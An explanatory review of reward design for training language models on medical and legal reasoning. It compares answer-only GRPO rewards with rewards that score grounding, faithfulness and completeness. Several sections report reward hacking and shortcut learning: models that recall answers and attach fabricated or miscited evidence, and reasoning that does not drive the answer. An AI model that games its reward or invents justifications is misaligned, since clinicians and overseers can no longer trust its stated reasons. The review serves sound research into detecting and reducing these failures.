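# Rewarding faithful and complete reasoning, not just correct answers, when training language models for high-stakes use

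## How answer-based training works, and what faithful and complete mean

A large language model is a program that generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, using probabilities it computes from the text so far. Developers build one in two broad stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. In post-training, developers adjust it for its intended use. A common post-training method for reasoning tasks is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a scoring rule gives the attempt a number called the reward, and an algorithm changes the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

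The simplest reward checks only the final answer. That suits mathematics, programming and multiple-choice exams, where a computer can compare an answer with a key. It suits medicine and law less well, because people in those fields act on the reasons as well as the answer, and a correct answer earns the same reward whether its justification is sound or invented. Researchers have responded with rewards that also score how faithful and complete the reasoning is. Most of the controlled experiments use medical exam questions and open models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, and many of the results exist only as preprints.

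### Learning from a group of attempts

*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) is the best-known demonstration of answer-based training. The company trained the model DeepSeek-R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, without first showing it worked examples. On mathematics problems, the model received a reward of 1 if its answer matched the reference answer and 0 otherwise. It was also rewarded for placing its reasoning between designated tags, but no rule scored the reasoning itself. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% with one attempt per problem.

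DeepSeek-AI deliberately left the reasoning unscored because it suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model could discover, and because it had seen that learned reward models are prone to reward hacking, in which training raises the score without improving the work. Checking an answer against an answer key takes little compute and is hard to game. Any reward that depends on the reasoning gives up some of that robustness, so there is a serious case for an outcome-only reward, which depends only on whether the final answer is correct.

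The algorithm behind these results is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains an additional network, often about as large as the model itself, to estimate how well an attempt ought to go. GRPO uses the average of a group of attempts instead. For each question the model writes G outputs (64 in *DeepSeekMath*, 16 in *DeepSeek-R1*), the checker gives output i a reward rᵢ, and the algorithm computes that output's advantage:

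Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

A positive advantage makes the output more likely on similar questions, and a negative one makes it less likely. A cap on each update keeps the probabilities from changing too much at once.

Suppose the model writes four outputs to a clinical question, two correct and two wrong. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. If one correct output works through the patient's findings and rules out the alternatives, while the other invents a laboratory value and reaches the same answer, both get +1. Of the wrong outputs, one may be careful until a slip in the last line and the other nonsense throughout, but both get −1. The algorithm also gives every token in an output the same advantage, so the sentence with the invented laboratory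 value is rewarded as much as the sentence that names the right drug. *FIPO* (2026) points out that each step therefore receives equal credit whatever it contributed.

When correct answers are rare, each one gets a larger advantage. If only one output in four is correct, its advantage is about +1.73 and each wrong output gets about −0.58. A lucky guess on a hard question is therefore reinforced more strongly than a well-argued answer to a question that the model gets right half the time. If all four outputs are correct, every reward equals the mean and the advantages are zero. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) describes this loss of signal in groups where most outputs score the same, which contribute almost nothing to the update even if most of their outputs were wrong. The signal also disappears when all four outputs reach the right answer but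 one argument is sound and three are fabricated. A reward that also scored the reasoning would give the sound argument a higher score than the fabricated ones. The reasoning score could be a term in a weighted sum or a gate that withholds credit from correct answers with bad support.

GRPO also penalizes the model for drifting away from a reference model, usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. Training maximizes roughly the advantage-weighted term minus β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from the reference model's. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty. It is 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath* and 0.001 in *DeepSeek-R1*, where DeepSeek-AI also replaced the reference with the latest model every 400 steps. Some developers drop the penalty to allow more exploration, as in *Empowering RepoQA-Agent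 based on Reinforcement Learning Driven by Monte-carlo Tree Search* (2025).

The penalty keeps a model's language from degenerating but does little to protect its reasoning. It applies to any departure from the reference model, whether the arguments get better or worse, and if the reference model already makes up justifications, staying close to it preserves that behavior. Still, an outcome-only reward need not damage reasoning. Sound argument often raises the chance of a right answer, and training will favor it to that extent. The reward gives no further incentive for sound reasoning, and in some experiments the reasoning has become less grounded in the evidence.

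### Why a professional needs more than the answer

A physician who reads a model's suggestion has to decide whether to act on it for a particular patient, usually without knowing the correct answer. But the physician can check whether the chart contains the findings the model relies on, whether those findings support the diagnosis, and whether the model has overlooked a dangerous alternative. Similarly, a correct prediction of how a court will rule is of limited use to a lawyer if the precedents cited for it do not exist, since the lawyer has to present those precedents to a judge. In *Clinical-R1*, Gu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) mainly criticize GRPO in medicine for optimizing for correctness alone, when clinicians need step-by-step justifications that they can follow and evaluate.

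In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) use the analogy of a medical student who has memorized that elderly patients with sudden confusion usually have delirium. The student will do well on exams but will misdiagnose a patient whose confusion has a cause visible only in a subtle finding on the electrocardiogram. A bad explanation for a right answer can also do direct harm by persuading the reader to stop checking.

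### Three meanings of "faithful"

Grounding means that the source or the facts of the case support each claim in the reasoning. Causal faithfulness means that the stated reasoning actually produced the model's answer. Factual accuracy of reasoning means that the claims are true, whatever their source and whether or not they produced the answer. Papers use "faithfulness" for all three, but a model can do well on one and badly on another.

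Bolla and colleagues give an example. They gave GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI, an exam question about a newborn with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a malformed great vessel of the heart, whose mother had taken lithium early in pregnancy. The model answered that tests would show low parathyroid hormone, and attributed this to DiGeorge syndrome, a disorder caused by a missing piece of chromosome 22. One of its reasons was the infant's small jaw and cleft palate. That reason is well grounded, since both features are in the case description, and factually accurate, since both occur in the syndrome. But when the researchers deleted those features from the question and asked again, the answer did not change, so by their test the reason had not influenced it. Deleting the heart defect did change the answer, so that reason passed the test.

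If the model had added that this infant's blood calcium was low, the claim would have been medically plausible but ungrounded. Low calcium is typical of the syndrome, but Bolla and colleagues' summary of the case contains no evidence of it. In an example from Gu and colleagues, a GRPO-trained model was asked which risk factor was responsible in the case of a 77-year-old woman with lymphoma who had received radiation for breast cancer years before. The model chose the earlier breast cancer, but the answer key names the radiation. The breast cancer is in the record, so the reference to it is grounded, but the claim that it was the cause is false. A claim can also be grounded but false when the source itself is wrong, such as when a model accurately reports an outdated guideline.

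A knowledgeable reader can judge grounding and factual accuracy from the text, but not causal faithfulness. In their survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) define faithfulness in this causal sense, as the degree to which the written steps correspond to the computation that produced the answer, and they separate it from correctness and plausibility. Reasoning can be correct but unfaithful if the model reaches the right answer by one route and writes down a different, valid one. It can also be faithful but incorrect if it accurately records a mistake. Plausibility is how convincing people find the text, and Pan and colleagues single out medical diagnosis and legal cases as areas where it leads people to trust a decision too much. They conclude that a reward model given only the generated text cannot distinguish reasoning that produced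 the answer from reasoning composed to fit it.

Researchers therefore test causal faithfulness by intervening, as Bolla and colleagues did when they deleted findings. Across six models and 150 questions, deleting a cited concept changed the answer only 23.3% of the time. This rate could understate faithfulness, because when several findings point to the same diagnosis, removing any one of them may not change the answer even if the model used them all. It could also overstate faithfulness, because a model whose answers vary between identical runs will sometimes change its answer after a deletion by chance. In the newborn case, two of the three reasons that passed were "DiGeorge syndrome" and "hypoparathyroidism", which are conclusions and not findings in the vignette, so it is hard to say what deleting them tested. Bolla and colleagues call the test behavioral and claim nothing about internal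 mechanisms.

Work of this kind is still scarce in medicine. Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026) reviewed the available instruments in *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* and called faithfulness the weakest dimension, having found only one clinical study that removes a model's stated reasons and checks whether its answer changes. There is at least one other, *Faithful or Just Plausible* (2026), which applies the same method to three closed commercial models, but their overall judgment seems right. Outside medicine, *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that one set of causal faithfulness scores ranged from under 10% to over 60% depending on the task, so a figure from one kind of question may not hold for another.

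Which meaning of "faithful" matters depends on the use. For a clinician checking one answer, a grounded and accurate argument may be enough, even if the model composed it afterwards, because the clinician can judge the argument on its merits. For a hospital deciding whether to rely on a model across thousands of patients, causal faithfulness matters much more, because only the reasons that drive the model's answers help predict where they will go wrong.

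Published scores often mix different meanings of faithfulness. Gu and colleagues' "faithfulness to medical knowledge" measure counts distinct claims that fit the case, agree with current standards of care and are factually accurate. It combines grounding with factual accuracy but does not measure causal faithfulness. Because it is a count, longer outputs have more chances to score.

### Two meanings of "complete"

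In its ordinary sense, completeness means that the reasoning covers what a competent expert would require. Medical educators had defined these requirements before anyone applied them to language models. The IDEA instrument, which Jiang and colleagues trace to Baker and colleagues in 2015, grades written clinical reasoning on an interpretive summary of the case, a differential diagnosis (the list of conditions that could explain it), an explanation of the reasoning, and the alternatives. Any disagreement among experts carries over into a reward based on their requirements, and human raters using IDEA agreed only moderately, with reliability coefficients between 0.53 and 0.64, where 1 would be perfect agreement. A revised version for hospital admission notes reached 0.84.

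How such a reward weighs different omissions also matters. Jiang and colleagues describe an experiment by Ismail and colleagues in which clinicians wrote 184 weighted criteria for five difficult scenarios. Leading models satisfied 80% to 90% of the simple, low-stakes criteria but only 32.4% to 41.7% of the safety-critical ones. An unweighted count would have made those outputs look far more complete than a clinician would consider them.

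Gu and colleagues use "comprehensiveness" in yet another sense, counting four behaviors: going back to correct an error, checking the answer, setting intermediate goals, and working backward from a candidate diagnosis to the evidence it would need. These behaviors are useful, but an output can show all of them and still omit a diagnosis that an expert would insist on excluding.

Completeness can also mean that the reasoning discloses every influence on the answer. Researchers usually measure this by planting a cue in the prompt, such as a remark that favors one option, and checking whether the model follows the cue and whether its reasoning mentions it. Pan and colleagues list several studies that use this method. An output could contain an excellent summary, a full differential and a fair treatment of alternatives, but still fail this test because the planted remark determined the answer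 and the reasoning didn't mention it. The method detects only the influences that researchers plant.

Causal faithfulness requires that a model's stated reasons affect its answer and that the model disclose whatever else influenced it. Deleting a cited finding can reveal that a stated reason didn't affect the answer, and planting a cue can reveal an influence the model didn't mention. It is clearer to count a hidden influence as a failure of causal faithfulness and to use "completeness" only for coverage of what an expert would require.

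### The medical exam questions

The medical experiments repeatedly use three sets of multiple-choice questions, all described by Gu and colleagues. MedQA comes from professional licensing exams in the United States, mainland China and Taiwan. Its English part has 12,723 questions, typically a short patient history followed by a question about diagnosis, mechanism or treatment. Gu and colleagues say each question has four options and Bolla and colleagues say five, which suggests that two versions exist. MedMCQA has more than 194,000 questions from Indian medical entrance exams, each with a written explanation of the answer. MedXpertQA is harder, with 4,460 questions across 17 specialties and 11 body systems. Some questions include clinical images, and experiments on text-only models leave those out. Before further training, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the small open model Gu and colleagues started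 from, answered 41.95% of MedQA questions correctly, 46.78% of MedMCQA and 10.51% of MedXpertQA.

These sets are convenient for reinforcement learning because a program can check a letter instantly. But because it checks only the letter, a random guess among four options earns the full outcome-only reward one time in four. The sets also differ from clinical work. Jiang and colleagues cite a study by Alaa and colleagues in which a leading model's correctness on exam items only weakly predicted its correctness on real cases, and the ranking of models could reverse between the two. They also cite a test of 21 models on 29 staged patient cases, where Rao and colleagues found the models strongest at the final diagnosis and weakest at the early work of listing possibilities and keeping them open. In a multiple-choice question, that early work is already done because the options are printed.

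## What rewarding only the answer does to the reasoning

To find out what an outcome-only reward does to reasoning, researchers have to score the same model's reasoning before and after training. *MedAgent-R1* (Chen, Zhang and Cai, 2026) reports the most direct comparison of this kind in medicine, which measured grounding. Its model, built on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, can search clinical guidelines, a database of drugs and diseases, and research abstracts up to eight times per question. It then writes an evidence summary, in which every claim should cite a numbered search result, and gives its answer.

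Chen and colleagues first trained this model on 38,000 worked examples written by larger models. They kept only examples that had a correct answer and whose claims, on average, followed from the search results according to an entailment model (a classifier that estimates whether one text supports another). They then ran GRPO for 1,000 steps, with eight attempts per question, rewarding only correct answers. To measure grounding, they took 800 questions from four medical benchmarks and had OpenAI's GPT-5.5 check each claim the model made against the results it cited. The fabrication rate is the share of claims that have no citation or whose citations do not support them.

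Average accuracy rose from 69.6% to 74.6%, but the fabrication rate also rose, from 16.5% to 31.8%. Coverage also got worse. Three physicians had listed the claims that a good evidence summary should contain for each question, and the model's overlap with those lists fell from 65.1 to 58.7 on a scale of 0 to 100. In the same experiment on a 14B model, accuracy rose from 73.5% to 77.8%, the fabrication rate rose from 15.2% to 30.5%, and overlap fell from 66.8 to 59.5.

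Once nothing rewarded grounding, it declined further than might be expected from the model losing what it had learned from examples selected for good grounding. Qwen2.5-7B without any of this training had a fabrication rate of 17.7% when the researchers gave it retrieved passages. That setup is easier in one respect, because the model does not have to choose its own searches, but the difference seems too large for this to explain fully.

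The figures also depend on GPT-5.5's judgment. Two physicians checked 300 claims and agreed with it on 91.3% of them. GPT-5.5 accepted 68% of the claims that need a small medical inference, while the physicians accepted 82%, so the 31.8% figure may be somewhat too high. The physicians looked only at the outcome-only model and a later model trained to cite properly, so they did not confirm the starting figure of 16.5%. But GPT-5.5 scored the model both before and after training, so its strictness alone is unlikely to explain why the rate doubled.

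GPT-5.5 also graded the outputs on five scales from 0 to 5. Outcome-only training raised medical correctness from 3.78 to 4.38 and internal consistency from 3.42 to 4.20, but lowered factual support from 3.25 to 2.82. The average of the five scales rose from 3.42 to 3.65, so an overall quality score would not have shown the drop in factual support.

Chen and colleagues also found a high fabrication rate, 25.2%, in Search-R1, another search model trained on answers alone. This is weaker evidence because Search-R1's developers trained it on general-knowledge questions and Chen and colleagues tested it on medical ones without further training, so the unfamiliar subject may account for some of the fabrication. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) avoids this problem by testing Search-R1 on HotpotQA, a set of general-knowledge questions that require combining several documents. The model's reasoning scored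 only 0.564 for faithfulness to the documents it had retrieved, and the best model tested scored 0.586. The weakness is therefore not confined to medicine, but without a score from before training, it is unclear whether the reward caused it.

### The same comparison at three model sizes

In *GRACE*, Pham, Le and Luu (2026) also measured grounding, this time with the source passages in the prompt. They counted a reasoning step as faithful if the passages support it or it follows validly from them. They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes with GRPO, rewarding only F1, a score for how well the answer matches the reference. Two larger models then judged the share of faithful steps. Each cell below gives the score before and after training.

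| Model size | F1, logic questions | F1, multi-document questions | Faithfulness, Qwen judge | Faithfulness, Gemma judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 50.7 → 53.5 | 17.7 → 39.1 | 67.7 → 63.6 | 68.2 → 64.8 |
| 4B | 69.5 → 70.2 | 49.1 → 53.8 | 77.3 → 77.7 | 74.3 → 75.6 |
| 8B | 69.7 → 73.5 | 53.2 → 60.2 | 78.3 → 76.1 | 78.4 → 77.5 |

Task scores rose at every model size. Faithfulness fell clearly at 1.7B, rose slightly at 4B and fell slightly at 8B. The two judges agree on the direction of each change, but they scored only 74.6 and 77.5 out of 100 at detecting unfaithful steps in a deliberately difficult set labeled by people. Changes of a point or two may therefore mean little. The 1.7B model's task scores improved most and it lost the most faithfulness, while the 4B model's improved least and it lost none. With only three models, this could be a coincidence.

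These losses are much smaller than the one in *MedAgent-R1*. In a third experiment, *FaithRL* (2026) found that the share of reasoning steps strictly supported by the evidence started at 51.4% and did not meaningfully improve under ordinary GRPO. These results suggest that an outcome-only reward often fails to improve grounding and sometimes damages it. The worst damage so far was in a model that controls its own searches.

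### Recalling the answer and citing afterwards

Chen and colleagues attribute the rise in fabrication to a shortcut. Qwen2.5-7B learned a good deal of medicine in pre-training and can often name the right drug without reading anything. Suppose it makes eight attempts at a question. In some, it finds the relevant guideline and works out the answer from it. In others, it recalls the answer, runs a search only because the format requires one, and fills the evidence summary with claims from memory. Both kinds of attempt earn the same reward if they end in the correct option.

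Equal rewards alone would not push the model toward either method. Chen and colleagues argue that the model comes to favor recall because it reaches high accuracy with less effort. An outcome-only reward does not penalize searching or length, so the extra effort of reading must matter because reading is harder to do correctly. An attempt that depends on reading can fail because the search returned the wrong document or because the model misread it, and recall avoids both risks. If recall leads to the right answer even slightly more often, GRPO will reinforce it, along with any unsupported claims in the same output, since every token receives the same advantage.

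In one of their cases, a 62-year-old man has newly diagnosed type 2 diabetes and had a heart attack two years ago. The outcome-only model ran one search and found a guideline recommending metformin plus a drug with proven cardiovascular benefit. It correctly answered metformin with empagliflozin. But only one of the three claims in its evidence summary came from the guideline. The other two came from memory and had no citation. One of them was that empagliflozin had reduced major cardiovascular events by 38% in its main trial. The trial found a 14% reduction in those events, and 38% was the reduction in cardiovascular deaths. A physician who believed the summary would greatly overestimate the drug's benefit, but this output would have received the maximum training reward.

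Chen and colleagues also found that the outcome-only model kept most of its accuracy when they replaced its search results with irrelevant ones, which supports their explanation. They think the problem is worse for search agents than for models that work from a fixed text, because an agent decides both what evidence to collect and how to use it.

*Chaining the Evidence* (Zhang, Lv et al., 2026) describes a similar shortcut in agents that search the web. Each training question identifies a person or thing through a chain of linked facts. An agent can find the right answer by checking only one or two of the facts, or by inventing a link and getting lucky. With the 64,000-token limit used in training, outcome-only GRPO raised a 4B agent's score on BrowseComp, a set of difficult web-search questions, from 7.7 to 12.9. With double that limit, it raised the score only from 14.1 to 14.7, and the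 agent did worse than before GRPO on two of the three other benchmarks. The agent may have learned shortcuts that don't benefit from a longer search, or it may simply have adapted to the shorter limit.

### The case that answer-based training improves reasoning

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, make the strongest argument on the other side. Let p be the share of attempts with correct reasoning, α the probability that correct reasoning leads to the right answer, and β the probability that incorrect reasoning does. In a large group of attempts, the average advantages are:

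Correct reasoning: (1 − p)(α − β) / σ

Incorrect reasoning: −p(α − β) / σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If α is greater than β, correct reasoning has a positive average advantage and incorrect reasoning a negative one. Training then makes correct reasoning more common, even though the reward depends only on the answer. For example, if half the attempts use correct reasoning, with α = 0.9 and β = 0.5, the average advantage is about +0.44 for correct reasoning and −0.44 for incorrect reasoning. Flawed arguments that reach the right answer still get a positive advantage, but flawed arguments reach it less often than correct ones.

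Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B on mathematics with a version trained with rewards only for correct answers. They counted a problem as solved only if at least one of K attempts had both a correct answer and correct reasoning. An 8B model judged each attempt's reasoning several times, and the researchers checked some of its judgments by hand. On the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions, the trained model did better at every K up to 1,024. When they counted answers alone, the original model caught up as K grew, because many of its correct answers came from flawed reasoning. The trained model's advantage was less clear on two easier sets of problems and absent on one that includes a lot of physics.

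They also repeated the training, tracked it step by step, and found that the share of correct answers with correct reasoning rose steadily. But after 180 steps, the model was answering most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, and a substantial fraction of those answers still had flawed reasoning. When nearly every attempt earns the same score, a reward based only on the answer provides little further training signal. By contrast, on the hard questions that *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) classes as unlearnable, the reasoning behind correct answers was poor at the start and did not improve with training.

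Wen and colleagues measured whether a mathematical argument is logically accurate and complete. This differs from grounding, since their problems have no source document to cite falsely. Their formula can still help explain the medical result if "grounded" replaces "correct". In a hypothetical group, half the attempts are based on reading and are right 70% of the time, and half are based on recall and are right 75% of the time. The grounded attempts then have an average advantage of about −0.06 and the recalled ones +0.06. These advantages are small, but training applies them repeatedly.

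The effect on the reasoning therefore depends on whether good reasoning makes a right answer more likely. Wen and colleagues assume that it does, but accept that the assumption can fail when a model's biases happen to produce correct answers. The assumption is probably safer for competition mathematics, where a model will seldom guess the right number, than for an exam question with four options. In Pham and colleagues' test set, 49.5% of the outputs with at least one unfaithful step still reached the right answer, although Pham and colleagues had chosen outputs that were hard to judge. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026), a theoretical paper, likewise concludes that the outcome depends on the problem's structure and the starting model. If the starting model is poor, correct intermediate steps may not lead to correct answers often enough for training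 to favor them.

Evidence from medicine is also favorable. *Knowledge or Reasoning?* (2025) measured factual accuracy by having GPT-4o split each output into steps, look up each step's medical claim in textbooks, and judge whether the two agreed. Reinforcement learning on medical questions raised the share of accurate steps in Qwen2.5-7B from 49.7% to 60.2%. Supervised training on worked examples raised it to 63.4%, and adding reinforcement learning after that raised it by less than a percentage point.

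This is consistent with Chen and colleagues, because a claim can agree with a textbook and still lack support in the source cited for it. PubMedQA, which asks about the abstracts of research papers, was an exception to the average result. On its questions, the supervised model's accuracy rose from 71.2% to 78.4% with reinforcement learning, but the share of accurate steps fell from 59.7% to 55.0%. Textbooks may be a poor check on claims about individual studies, so the fall could be partly due to how the steps were checked.

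### Whether the answer depends on the reasoning

Results on causal faithfulness are also mixed. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 kinds of puzzle and reasoning task. They cut the model's reasoning off at successive points and measured how much the probability of its final answer differed from that with the full reasoning. If the difference is close to zero, the model had in effect settled on its answer before it began to reason. They also tested whether a second model, GPT-4o-mini, would give the same answer from the reasoning alone as from the reasoning and the question together, which shows whether the reasoning is clear enough to follow without the question.

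During outcome-only training, the model's answers came to depend less on its reasoning on 19 of the 40 tasks, and the reasoning became less clear on 17. Dependence and clarity both rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. In geometry, where both rose, the trained model wrote out slopes, line equations and the point where the lines met, and its answer depended on them. In matrix manipulation, its accuracy could improve while its reasoning shrank to a vague plan.

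Yu and colleagues suspected that the model could do many of these tasks without reasoning, so they trained another copy to answer directly. On the tasks where the first model's reasoning ended up scoring low on both measures, the copy was about as accurate or better.

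## Rewards that check the form of the reasoning

The simplest way to include reasoning in the reward is to check its layout. A short program with no medical knowledge can confirm that an output contains an analysis followed by a conclusion, or that the conclusion mentions the analysis. This is almost as quick as checking a multiple-choice answer against a key, and it needs no second model whose mistakes the model being trained could learn to exploit. The hope is that a model will reason better if it has to set out its reasoning as a clinician would.

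Gu and colleagues tried this with Clinical-R1-3B. Their method, Clinical-Objective Relative Policy Optimization (CRPO), is GRPO with a richer reward. The CRPO in *Mental-R1* (2026) is a different method, Cognitive Relative Policy Optimization, which regulates a model's uncertainty at each stage of a mental health assessment.

### The CRPO reward

The reward for one output is:

r = k × accuracy + clinical reasoning + 0.5 × consistency

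Accuracy is 1 if the model picks the right option and 0 otherwise, and k is 10. The clinical reasoning term is 1 if one tagged section separates a quick, intuitive reading of the case from a deliberate analysis and another gives the conclusion. It rises to 1.5 if the conclusion refers back to the reasoning section. Gu and colleagues took the split between intuition and analysis from dual-process accounts of medical thinking, in which physicians use pattern recognition to suggest a diagnosis and analysis to test it. Consistency is the share of "effective" tokens in the output and is meant to stop the model from drifting into other languages or irrelevant text. The maximum is 12.

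Gu and colleagues print the model's output for a woman with lymphoma who had received radiation for breast cancer. The output first lists her age, her symptoms and the size of the mass in her armpit. It then goes through the options, classing the swollen nodes as part of the illness rather than a risk factor, and distinguishing the earlier cancer from the radiation that treated it. It correctly concludes that the radiation was responsible. The output earns 10 for accuracy, 1 for structure and 0.5 for referring back. If 96% of the tokens are effective, consistency adds 0.48, for a total of 11.98.

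The same output with the wrong option would score 1.98. A correct letter with no structure would score at least 10, so a right answer always scores higher than a wrong one. When all the outputs are correct, however, only the small terms determine which ones GRPO reinforces.

If the model had invented a blood test result in its reasoning section and cited it in the conclusion, the score would still be 11.98, because no term in the reward compares the reasoning section with the case. Gu and colleagues argue that CRPO discourages unsupported additions by requiring the conclusion to point to something already in the reasoning section, but this requirement doesn't penalize a finding invented in the reasoning section itself. The reward checks only structure and the final letter, so any improvement in grounding or factual accuracy has to come as a side effect.

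### Clinical-R1 against ordinary GRPO

Gu and colleagues looked for such side effects by training two pairs of models on MedQA, all starting from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. One pair went straight to reinforcement learning. The other pair had a cold start, learning first from reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 had written for about 5,000 of the questions, then through reinforcement learning on the remaining 5,000 or so. In each pair, one model trained with the CRPO reward and the other with a reward for correct answers and a general thinking format. Each model made five attempts per question.

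The researchers tested the models on held-out MedQA questions and on two benchmarks not used in training, MedMCQA and the text-only part of MedXpertQA. Two judges, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-5, counted several things in each output. "Sound claims" are medically accurate statements that fit the case. "Findings cited" are explicit links from a patient detail to an inference, a measure of grounding. "Options rejected" are wrong answers that the model dismisses for a valid reason, an aspect of completeness. "Hallucinations" are claims with no support in the case or in medical standards, so this count mixes grounding with factual accuracy. Each cell gives results for the untrained model, GRPO and CRPO, in that order, all without a cold start.

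| Benchmark | Accuracy (%) | Sound claims | Findings cited | Options rejected | Hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 46.78 / 49.87 / 55.13 | 4.66 / 4.71 / 7.13 | 1.42 / 1.51 / 5.36 | 1.84 / 1.75 / 2.79 | 0.40 / 0.85 / 0.64 |
| MedQA | 41.95 / 50.35 / 52.41 | 6.38 / 6.85 / 9.28 | 3.92 / 4.14 / 5.35 | 2.50 / 2.43 / 2.77 | 0.69 / 1.21 / 1.06 |
| MedXpertQA | 10.51 / 12.64 / 14.88 | 6.25 / 6.88 / 9.27 | 3.61 / 3.88 / 5.33 | 4.14 / 4.01 / 3.79 | 0.69 / 1.13 / 1.05 |

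CRPO did better than GRPO on almost every measure, including accuracy. The exception is the rejection of wrong options on MedXpertQA, the hardest benchmark, where CRPO scored below both GRPO and the untrained model. Gu and colleagues describe the rejection of wrong options as one of the two faithfulness measures that improved most, but that is true only on MedMCQA. On MedQA it rose by 14%, less than the measures of sound claims and findings cited.

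CRPO's outputs contained fewer hallucinations than GRPO's, but more than those of the model before any training. GRPO increased the number of hallucinations on every benchmark and more than doubled it on MedMCQA.

With a cold start, the accuracy gap on MedMCQA was wider, with GRPO at 48.86% and CRPO at 58.10%. On MedQA, the scores were 51.07% and 53.07%, and on MedXpertQA, 12.64% and 16.14%. Gu and colleagues do not explain why the largest gain came on an exam that the models had not trained on. They also give no error margins, and the two-point difference on MedQA could be chance. Hallucinations fell from 0.81 to 0.66 on MedMCQA but barely changed on the other two benchmarks (0.81 to 0.76 and 0.80 to 0.79), and they stayed above the untrained model's count on all three.

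The other cold-start counts may be unreliable. The preprint gives the cold-started CRPO model exactly 12.95 sound claims, 5.76 findings cited and 3.36 options rejected on all three benchmarks. Independent measurements are unlikely to match to two decimal places on three exams, so this looks like a copying error. In the copy held by the University of Oxford, Gu and colleagues instead give 9.15, 5.47 and 3.24 for MedMCQA. In both copies, the cold-started CRPO model cited more findings and rejected more options on MedMCQA than the cold-started GRPO model, which cited 2.31 and rejected 2.33.

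The four behaviors that Gu and colleagues count as comprehensiveness were all more frequent under CRPO than under GRPO, on every benchmark and with or without a cold start. But for some of them the cold start mattered more than the reward. On MedMCQA, models trained with GRPO and no cold start backtracked to correct an error 0.40 times per output. Switching to CRPO raised this to 0.73, while keeping GRPO and adding a cold start raised it to 1.88. Imitating DeepSeek-R1's reasoning seems to have taught backtracking more effectively than the format reward did.

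### Longer outputs and higher counts

These scores are counts, so longer outputs can inflate them, and the models' outputs did differ in length. Gu and colleagues report that GRPO shortened outputs aggressively, while CRPO's explanations were longer than GRPO's but shorter than those from the cold start. *ConRub-Med* (2026) describes a similar effect in training: a reward that only added points seemed to favor longer answers that touched on more criteria, even if some of the added material was unsupported.

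Comparing the counts with one another roughly corrects for length. On MedQA, CRPO's outputs contained 35% more sound claims and 29% more cited findings than GRPO's. On MedXpertQA, the increases were 35% and 37%. The CRPO model therefore wrote more of both on these two benchmarks, but did not tie a noticeably larger share of its claims to the patient. On MedMCQA, sound claims rose by about half, but cited findings rose to three and a half times GRPO's level, which extra length alone can't easily explain.

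The same correction makes CRPO's hallucination counts look better. For every ten sound claims, the untrained model made 0.9 hallucinations on MedMCQA and 1.1 on each of the other two benchmarks. The rates were the same after CRPO, but rose to 1.8, 1.8 and 1.6 after GRPO. So GRPO made the reasoning less reliable per claim, while CRPO made it longer and left it about as reliable. A physician would still find more false statements in a CRPO output than in one from the untrained model, along with more true ones.

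These results all depend on the judges' counts, which Gu and colleagues did not compare with physicians' judgments. They acknowledge that automatic scoring may not match human judgment and that human evaluation is needed.

Even if the gains are real, it is hard to say which part of the reward produced them. CRPO adds a bonus for structure, a bonus for referring back and a consistency term, and Gu and colleagues did not train a model with any one of them removed. In the printed examples, the GRPO model writes in a plain thinking section and the CRPO model uses the two-part clinical format, so the layout changed along with the reward. The untrained model also received the clinical template and cited only 1.42 findings per output on MedMCQA, which suggests that layout alone is not enough, though a 3B model may not follow such a template closely without training.

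The structure bonus probably had most of its effect early in training. Models learn to produce tags quickly, and once every output in a group has them, the bonus no longer affects the advantages. *MedCaseAgent* (2026), which trains a model to write case reports on rare diseases, gives its two formatting terms a weight of 0.10 each and its four content terms 0.20 each because formatting scores tend to saturate early. Other developers reward form more heavily. *RARL* (2025), which trains a model to answer questions about medical images, gives 1 point for exactly the right tags, 0.1 for partial tagging, and a further reward for longer output. The length reward prevents trivial one-line reasoning, but it also encourages padding.

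Training with CRPO was also unstable, particularly without a cold start. The model's probabilities moved away from the reference model's so quickly that training could become inefficient or converge only partly. Gu and colleagues suggest that adaptive updates might help. They also note that their starting models had no specialized medical pre-training, which limits the knowledge available for reasoning.

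### Rewarding references to earlier reasoning

The bonus for referring back is the part of CRPO most closely aimed at faithfulness, so it matters how the program detects a reference. Gu and colleagues do not explain this in their written description. They call the reward rule-based, which suggests some kind of text match, but matching one keyword would be much easier for the model than matching a particular finding.

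*ReFIne* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2025) defines such a rule for mathematics. The models write separate sections that restate the problem, list the facts and lay out a plan, followed by a section of detailed reasoning. They earn a cross-reference reward of one third of a point for each of the words "understanding", "facts" and "plan" that appears anywhere in the detailed reasoning. Even the sentence "the plan is irrelevant" would earn the third of a point for "plan". The cross-reference reward has the same weight as each of the three other rewards, which are for correctness, section order and the accuracy of the model's stated confidence.

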